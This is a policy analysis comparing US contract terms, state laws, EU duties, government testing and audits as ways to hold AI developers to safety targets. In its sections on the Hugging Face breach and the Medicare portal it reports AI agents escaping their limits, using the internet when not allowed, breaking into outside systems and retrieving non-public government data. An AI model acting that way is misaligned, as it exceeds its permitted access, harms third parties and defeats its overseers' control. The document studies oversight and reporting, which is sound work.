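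## What current contracts and laws require of AI developers

The GSA clause mostly requires a company that sells a language model to a US agency to look after the government's data. It does not require the company to write a safety case, as a supplier to Britain's Ministry of Defence must. California and New York have passed laws that require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The European Union goes further and requires developers to reduce the largest risks, although it lets them propose how much risk is acceptable.

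### Where the GSA clause came from

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, explained the principles in a memo on 11 December. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), the memo requires language models to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty and not to favour "ideological dogmas". The General Services Administration (GSA) then put these principles into a draft contract clause, along with many other terms, and Congress did not vote on the order, the memo or the clause.

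GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Several of its terms could have made AI systems safer. The government could withhold from the contractor the benchmarks it would use to test the system, which would have made it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. The contractor had to give the government a way to intervene in the system's work, and had to warn the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails.

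### The ban on refusals

Another term in the March draft could have made AI systems less safe. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company that supplied the model.

A developer might have a policy of refusing all questions about how a virus could become more transmissible, because it can't be sure who is asking or where the answer will go. Under the March draft, it could not have relied on that policy to refuse a health agency researcher doing lawful research.

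The ban did not require the developer to retrain the model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model could apparently have stayed. Separate filters that block requests before they reach the model would have been harder to defend. The agency and the contractor could also agree to change the ban in a particular order, but they could not do the same with the terms on incident reporting or unbiased AI. A developer with enough bargaining power might therefore have kept its policy.

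*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, connected the draft clause to the government's public break with Anthropic, which had disagreed with the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models.

GSA withdrew the broad licence in its second draft, published on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a narrower licence, limited to the purposes and scope of the contract. It is less clear whether the second draft kept the refusal ban. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists the ban as a term of the March draft. The law firm Jones Walker places it in paragraph (b) of the clause, but the March draft has it in paragraph (d), so the firm may have been describing the June draft.

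GSA issued the final text on 28 September. Neither FedScoop's account of it nor Legal 500's guide for contractors mentions a ban on refusals. GSA probably dropped the explicit ban, since the guide would be unlikely to leave out such a controversial term.

Under the final clause, however, the government's terms take precedence over any conflicting company policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Whether a developer's usage policy conflicts depends on what the agency is buying. A policy against discussing viruses doesn't conflict with an order for a model to answer questions about pensions, but if the order is for biological research, the agency could argue that the policy prevents the developer from delivering the service it promised.

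### What the final clause protects

The final clause applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. The clause does not cover a contractor that uses a chatbot to draft its own invoices, or one that sells the government a product in which the model is incidental.

Most of the clause's duties concern data. A contractor may not use government data to train models for other customers unless the contract expressly allows it. The contractor must keep the data separate from other customers' data and, when the contract ends, delete the data and the weights of any model it customised with them. The clause also covers "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works. For example, an agency's questions about several foreign ports might together suggest a planned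 operation, even if no single question did.

These duties protect the public in one respect, because government data include people's tax and health records. But as FedScoop and Legal 500 describe it, the final clause does not require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights of its general model from theft or refuse to help someone make a weapon.

The clause keeps a few safety terms from the March draft, including the seven-day warning about weaker guardrails. The warning can help an agency decide whether to stop using a model, but it doesn't help other customers unless the agency passes it on. MeriTalk reports that the government must also have "commercially reasonable" means of overseeing the model and intervening. If an AI agent takes several steps to complete a task, the contractor must make a summary of the recorded steps available. The summary could help investigators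 reconstruct an accident, but it doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

A contractor normally has to give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model. Legal 500 notes that the clause has separate rules for emergency changes and for changes that reduce safety or performance. If the 30-day rule applied to every change, a developer that discovered a serious flaw would have to leave it in place for a month, which could be dangerous.

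GSA also removed most of the language about unbiased AI. The contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that contractors must still provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, even though the list itself is gone. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, but that the final text left less room for this than the drafts had.

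The final clause therefore mainly protects the government's data and its ability to use what it has bought. GSA could have asked for much more, because the clause overrides the vendors' own terms and GSA buys for many agencies.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines frontier models and large frontier developers by the same thresholds as New York's act.

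A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework.

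SB 53 covers models that a developer has not released. A developer might use a new model internally for months to write software before selling the model, and an AI agent could escape its limits during that time. The developer's framework must therefore cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks.

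New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and requires a similar framework. Illinois's SB 315 is also about to take effect, so a developer may soon have to comply with three state laws.

California and New York have chosen management-based regulation, which lets a company replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. It also lets the company replace a demanding test with an easier one if it publicly explains the change.

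### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Above that level, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means the model could cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing this risk. Since August 2025, the Act's duties for such models have applied to any company that puts them on the EU market, wherever it is based.

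A developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- provide an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the equipment that runs it.

The duties to mitigate risks and provide adequate security cover a developer's results as well as its written plans. A company could follow its own plan fully and still break the law if its security was poor.

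But the act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after consulting more than a thousand companies, academics and other participants. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

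The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines levels of capability and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce that risk before going ahead with the model. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report, similar to a safety case, explaining why the risks are acceptable.

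The developer still proposes the standard, but must defend it to an authority that can reject it. In California, nobody has the power to reject a framework for setting limits that are too lenient.

The GSA clause requires contractors to disclose whether they have modified a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk. A developer that adds a safeguard to comply with the EU AI Act might therefore have to report it to its US customer, just as it would a change demanded by a hostile government. The developer can keep the safeguard, because the clause requires only disclosure.

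### Following a plan and being safe enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that no US law requires an AI developer's safety practices to be adequate. The texts of the California and New York laws largely support this claim.

Suppose a developer publishes a framework under which it will ask a model 100 questions about biological weapons and release the model unless it answers at least 95 correctly. Experts might think a model that answers 60 correctly is already dangerous. If the developer runs the test and releases a model that scores 80, it has done what it promised. California could penalise the developer for skipping the test or misleading the public about the result, but not for setting the threshold at 95.

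Legislators in both states considered a stricter duty. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's bill, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created such a risk, but later amendments removed the ban.

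ARI's claim is too broad if it covers all US law. Courts can hold a careless developer liable for negligence, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, which it has taken to include inadequate protection of customers' data. But neither negligence law nor the FTC's authority was written for frontier AI, and a negligence claim usually has to wait until someone has been harmed. The claim is more accurate if it means that California's and New York's frontier AI laws set no minimum level of safety.

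The GSA clause does set a standard of adequacy, but it applies to data protection. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must use "appropriate safeguards" to prevent unauthorised access to government information. A contractor could not meet this standard by following its own weak plan. GSA was evidently willing to judge whether a company's security was good enough when government information was at risk.

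One defence of the state laws is that a legislature can't require adequate safety before anyone knows what that means. Published frameworks let researchers compare companies' tests and thresholds, and a regulator could later turn the best of them into a common standard. But specific promises are easier to break than vague ones, and if developers respond by writing vaguer frameworks, those will be harder to compare and enforce.

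A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to explain why its thresholds are low enough and letting a regulator reject poor explanations. This would be close to the EU's approach and wouldn't require the legislature to choose a number.

### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, the day after GSA issued its final clause, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump issued an executive order on the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Legal 500.

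The accord is a signed agreement with the government, but unlike in a purchase contract, the government isn't buying anything. A company that breaks the accord therefore has no payment to lose, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord covers more than the products that agencies buy, and an external auditor could find problems that a contracting officer would never see. But a company could withdraw just when the accord became expensive to follow. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

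Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI by early October 2026. One of the stricter proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Neither SB 53 nor New York's act sets a condition for release.

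Other federal proposals would restrict the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override it with a federal law. A developer deciding how much to invest in complying with SB 53 therefore has to consider whether the law will last.

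### When each instrument starts to apply

A large developer in California might train a model with 10²⁷ operations, use it internally for six months, then sell it to European companies and later to a US agency.

SB 53 applies throughout because it covers a company that has started to train a frontier model. The EU's duties apply because the company intends to put the model on the European market. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The GSA clause has no effect until the agency buys the model. By then, the company may have been running it for a year or more, and any accident during training or internal use would already have happened.

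However, the clause can cover a small developer that California's law does not, because its model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An agency might use such a model to decide who gets a benefit, and mistakes could harm many people without coming close to a catastrophe as the state laws define it. A contract can address these smaller harms because the agency knows how it will use the model.

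### Who takes part in writing the rules

The people whom an AI accident might harm are rarely parties to a government contract. In *The Contracting State* (2000), Jody Freeman, an American scholar of administrative law, warned that people outside a contract may have no part in negotiating it and no right to enforce it. To make a regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a draft, consider the public's comments and be ready to defend the result in court, whereas a contract needs only the agreement of those who sign it.

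*Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003) argues that a government can use contracts to make private companies accept public duties, such as openness and fair treatment, in return for its business.

The first draft of the GSA clause fits Freeman's warning. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that GSA released it through the process for updating its purchasing schedule, without the usual public rulemaking. GSA initially allowed two weeks for comments, then extended the deadline to 3 April. It planned to give companies already on the schedule 60 days to accept the new terms. GSA officials can grant exceptions to such changes but often refuse, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

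GSA consulted much more openly on the second draft. It published the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, accepted comments until 3 August and held a public listening session in July. It received more than 75 comments. Palantir, a data analysis company, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, while four civil society groups criticised the unbiased AI principles in a joint letter. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which information about the government's use of AI needed protection. The final definition of "government usage context" closely resembles her test.

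It is less clear how much the comments influenced GSA's decision to go ahead. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that the memo containing the final clause gives its approval date as July, before the comment period ended. The final version omits several terms that commenters had criticised, so GSA must have either kept revising the text after that date or accepted many of the objections early.

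A standard government contract can receive nearly as much public scrutiny as a regulation, but the agency chose to allow this scrutiny and could choose differently next time. The public also has no part when an agency and a company later adjust the terms of a particular order. If that company is one of the few that can supply what the agency needs, those adjustments might matter more than the standard clause.

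The clause's history also complicates Freeman's more hopeful argument. The executive order did use the government's buying power to impose public norms on private companies, but they were the norms of one administration. A different president could use the same power to require stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and the next could remove them.

Legislation gives more people a say, but not equal influence. Developers helped weaken New York's bill during an entirely public process. The EU's code had more than a thousand participants, but the largest developers had extra leverage because the code was voluntary and would have been much less useful if they had refused to sign it.

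### How quickly the rules can change

Contracts have a smaller speed advantage over legislation than the GSA clause suggests. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in about nine months, and the legislature added most of its duties for frontier developers in the last three months. Legislators could move this quickly partly because they had spent most of 2024 debating SB 1047, and because Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after he vetoed that bill.

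The EU was much slower. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the EU adopted it in May 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The original proposal had no rules for such models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

Once the rules exist, a contract is easier to revise. GSA can change its clause with another memo, at least until it completes the formal rulemaking it has promised. A useful safety term could therefore appear in new contracts within months, and the ban on refusals could return just as quickly.

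The new clause takes longer to reach existing contracts. Contracting officers may add it to them but don't have to, and companies on the schedule receive changes in batches. GSA planned to include the clause in an update scheduled for 6 November, according to Wiley Rein. Two agencies using the same model may therefore have different rights for a while.

Legislatures can also delegate the details likely to become outdated first, such as a threshold based on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

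## Who can see whether the target is met

A developer is usually the first to know whether it has met a safety target, because it keeps the logs, runs most of the tests and employs the people who notice when something goes wrong. A contracting officer can demand only the information that the contract provides for, while a regulator can compel a developer to hand over information only as far as the law allows.

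### Reports that developers write

The easiest information to get comes from the developer. The GSA clause lets an agency ask for documents about a model it is buying and for a summary of the steps an AI agent took. SB 53 covers more of the company's work, but only some of the information becomes public. Large developers publish their risk assessments for new models, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains. They send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models and reports of critical safety incidents through a confidential channel, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes.

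The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text of the act on Counsel Stack. The exemption protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking the summaries for gaps.

Outsiders can check what developers publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety plan. The group could compare the plan with OpenAI's public statements, but it had no right to the internal records that might settle the question. California's attorney general can seek such records, but his office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

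### Documents that developers keep to themselves

A buyer that wants a developer's internal records has to ask for them before it signs the contract. Audit clauses in US government contracts mostly let officials examine costs and bills. An agency could add a right to read the developer's log of safety incidents, but the developer might refuse or charge more. If the developer later withheld the log, the agency would have to sue or stop buying.

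Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. This lets it demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies, and fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code, for this purpose.

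US state attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate a possible violation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

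California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and said the company had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents, Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told California's investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

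If the figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been minor or still under investigation. But an authority that can demand records doesn't have to rely on the company's judgement about which incidents matter.

### Testing by government institutes

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

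By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model can do when safeguards don't block it. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which few private auditors could offer.

Like the White House Accord, these agreements don't involve a purchase. A developer can decline to take part, and one that does take part decides what to fix. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article by Hatheway (2026), argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. It also points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government rather than as an independent evaluator. Voluntary testing can still help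 if it reveals a flaw that the developer didn't know about and wants to fix, but it is much less useful when the fix would delay a profitable release.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 extended this approach. It asked officials to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of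 AI Models*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to assess the scope of the access and the safeguards around it before taking part.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, also tests models with developers' consent, but it has no legal power to demand a model. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the Hugging Face breach, were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. Government testing had therefore identified the relevant ability, but such tests can't show whether agents are already exceeding their limits inside the developer's own network.

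Testing before release would also have missed the other model. Axios reports that an internal research model was the main driver of the intrusion, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release that model. Making the 30-day review compulsory would not have changed this. To cover such models, a legislature would have to require testing before a developer uses them internally.

A contracting officer can make a test a condition of purchase, and the GSA clause reserves a right to test, but these tests cover only the product on sale. The Commission can evaluate models whether or not any government is a customer. Both kinds of test share the limits of any evaluation, including that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

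### Auditors who depend on their clients

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor can examine records and staff as well as models, so an audit may reveal problems that a test would miss. How much it reveals may depend on who chooses and who pays the auditor. The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution. The factory chose and paid the firm. The safeguards were strict on paper. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the licence of an auditor that filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should typically have cost around 40,000, so some auditors had evidently not taken all the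 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories in two regions and randomly placed about half in the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
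- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a few weeks and without warning the factory. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at factories in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For one common air pollutant, auditors there reported that 7% of readings were above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who made up a number in that range could pass the factory without drawing attention.

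Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the new system probably didn't just attract more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The fall was clear for water pollution, but the smaller fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

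The results can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays the fee, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe.

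### What carries over to AI auditors

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system hid about two-thirds of the readings that were over the limit. In the earlier example, an inspector had a 25% chance of catching a developer that skipped a $50 million safety effort, so a penalty of $200 million was enough. If an AI developer's auditor hid the same share of what it found, the chance would fall to about 8% and the necessary penalty would rise to $600 million.

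A regulator could copy the central fund fairly easily. New York already charges large developers a levy to pay for its oversight office, and a similar levy could pay auditors. A single agency would find such a fund harder to arrange, but it could choose the auditor itself and add the audit fee to the contract price.

Random assignment would work less well for AI developers than it did in Gujarat, which had around 40 audit firms for hundreds of factories. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model thoroughly, and there are few developers to audit, so an auditor could guess that it would audit the same developer again within a year or two. Each new auditor would also need access to sensitive systems, which would give thieves more people to target.

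Back-checks work only for things that can be measured twice. A second team could rerun a test on the same version of a model, if the developer had kept a copy, or search a sample of logs for incidents that the auditor had missed. But if the team disagreed with the auditor's judgement that a safety plan is "adequate", that would not show that the auditor had made an error. A bonus for accuracy might therefore push auditors towards the parts of the job that a second team can check, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

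Factories in Gujarat also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the experiment. More truthful audits of AI developers would probably change little if nobody acted on the findings.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company could read monitoring alerts as they arrive and ask why staff dismissed one, whereas an annual auditor sees the developer for a few weeks. Contracting agencies and regulators already place staff on site in other industries. The Pentagon's contract management agency has staff at the plants of large defence suppliers, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. A contracting officer would have to negotiate a place for an evaluator and would find it hard to justify access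 to work unrelated to the purchase, but a legislature could require access to all of the developer's work on frontier models.

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face breach. They published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The first warning signs had appeared about six weeks earlier. OpenAI disclosed those signs in its own technical report, but outside investigators didn't examine how its staff had handled them. An evaluator with a legal right of access could have investigated events from May onward.

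Money and access can influence an evaluator too. METR receives computing credits from the developers it works with, as Hatheway notes, and it needs their permission to test unreleased models. A developer could therefore make METR's work much harder by withdrawing its help, which a statutory right of access would prevent. This doesn't show that METR has softened any finding.

Employees already have the access that outsiders lack. SB 53 protects certain staff of frontier developers from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations of the act. A separate federal statute protects employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it applies without the contractor's agreement. But employees may not recognise a warning sign, or may doubt that it is serious enough for the law to protect them, so neither contracting agencies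 nor regulators can rely on them to report every problem.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had two chances to notice the problem before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

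The attack took place between 9 and 13 July. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's confirmation roughly ten days after the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, 24 days after its own alert.

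OpenAI may not have had to report the breach to any state authority. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also describes the breach as outside the state's disclosure rules. LawAI calls the answer under the California, New York and Illinois laws "far from clear". One difficulty is that nobody was hurt, so the breach would probably have to qualify under the provisions on deceptive models, and lawyers could dispute whether it does.

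### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned about the access from OpenAI 83 days later. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

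| Period in 2026 | What the delay consisted of | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet documented the access | up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | at least 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | The agency knew but the prime minister's office did not | 9 |

OpenAI found that its agent had got into a Medicare portal only because it was reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's statement that it waited to tell agencies because it wanted to complete its investigation and give them a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July, it had published early findings on the Hugging Face breach and promised a full report later.

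The government also added some delay. OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff read it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The national AI Safety Institute heard about the weakness on 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

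### Which duties would have shortened the delays

A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have moved the Medicare notice from 10 September to about 15 August, but the agency would still have learned about the access eight weeks after it happened. To shorten that delay, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents continuously, or at least to review the logs of every run within a few days. This would probably cost more than a reporting deadline, because it would apply to every run and not just the ones that go wrong.

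Neither version of the 72-hour rule would clearly have covered the Medicare access. The GSA clause protects data that pass through a model the government has bought, but this agent was working for OpenAI. New York's act wasn't yet in force, and its definition mostly requires death or injury. A government with enough buying power could fix the gap in the GSA clause by requiring in its contracts that the developer report within 72 hours whenever any of its models enters a government system without permission. This wouldn't help a private victim such as Hugging Face, but a statute could require developers to notify whoever owns the system.

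A contract or a regulator could also name an office to receive such notices at any hour. This would cost little and might have cut several days from the nine that Australia's government took to tell its own leaders.

The Hugging Face breach shows the need for an earlier reporting trigger. Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly, so faster notice afterwards would mainly have told it who was responsible. If a law had required developers to report near misses, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have led to a notice by 30 June, nine days before the attack began. But a regulator would have had to recognise the danger among what might be hundreds of similar notices and act on it within those nine days, which seems unlikely for a new office with few staff.

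A duty to stop would have been more reliable. CyberScoop reported that after the breach, OpenAI said it would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if they didn't resolve it. California alleges that when another agent escaped its limits on 20 September, OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers intervened. If that is true, the new safeguards had not fully worked. An inspector could test an automatic pause by staging a false alarm, without waiting for a real escape.

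Outsiders sometimes find what both the developer and the authorities have missed. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to attack a US Department of Education website. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language report relaying the Associated Press, also reports that Transluce found other uncontrolled activity on government sites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. A website's owner may see an intruder but be unable to tell which company's agent it was. The developer's logs could show this if the developer keeps them and somebody has the power to make it search them.

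## What each instrument can take away

Catching a developer that skipped its safety work changes little unless the developer then loses something. In the earlier model, the expected loss has to be at least as large as the cost of the work. A contracting officer can take away a sale and make later sales harder to win. A regulator can fine the developer, and in the European Union it can also take a model off the market.

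### From a withheld payment to a ban on new contracts

The mildest contractual sanction is a smaller payment. Under the standard US terms for buying commercial services, an agency can ask the contractor to redo faulty work at no extra charge, or reduce the price. The reduction is simple to calculate when the fault has an obvious monetary value, as when a chatbot is offline for three days in a month. It is much harder to calculate when a contractor failed to report a weakened safeguard and nothing went wrong.

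An agency can also send a cure notice, which tells the contractor what is wrong and sets a deadline, often ten days, for fixing it. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft of the GSA clause required written notice and a chance to cure before the government could terminate for cause. MeriTalk reports that the final clause requires daily status updates after a security incident until the contractor has resolved it. For safety, such requirements are often more useful than taking money from the contractor, because the agency mainly wants the fault fixed.

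Suspension of use is the fastest serious sanction. An agency can cut off its own staff's access in an afternoon and argue about payment later, but this doesn't protect the developer's other customers. The March draft would have let the government keep a system suspended until the contractor had resolved any issues to the government's satisfaction, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Mondaq objected that a vendor could not have seen the test results or challenged the method before the government acted.

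The government can end most contracts in two ways. If it terminates for convenience, it alleges no fault and pays for the work done so far and some of the costs of stopping. If it terminates for cause, the contractor loses most of that protection and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. The March draft of the GSA clause also made the contractor liable for the "reasonable decommissioning costs" of removing a system that violated the unbiased AI principles. FedScoop reports that the final version caps decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the order, or at most $2.5 million on a $10 million order.

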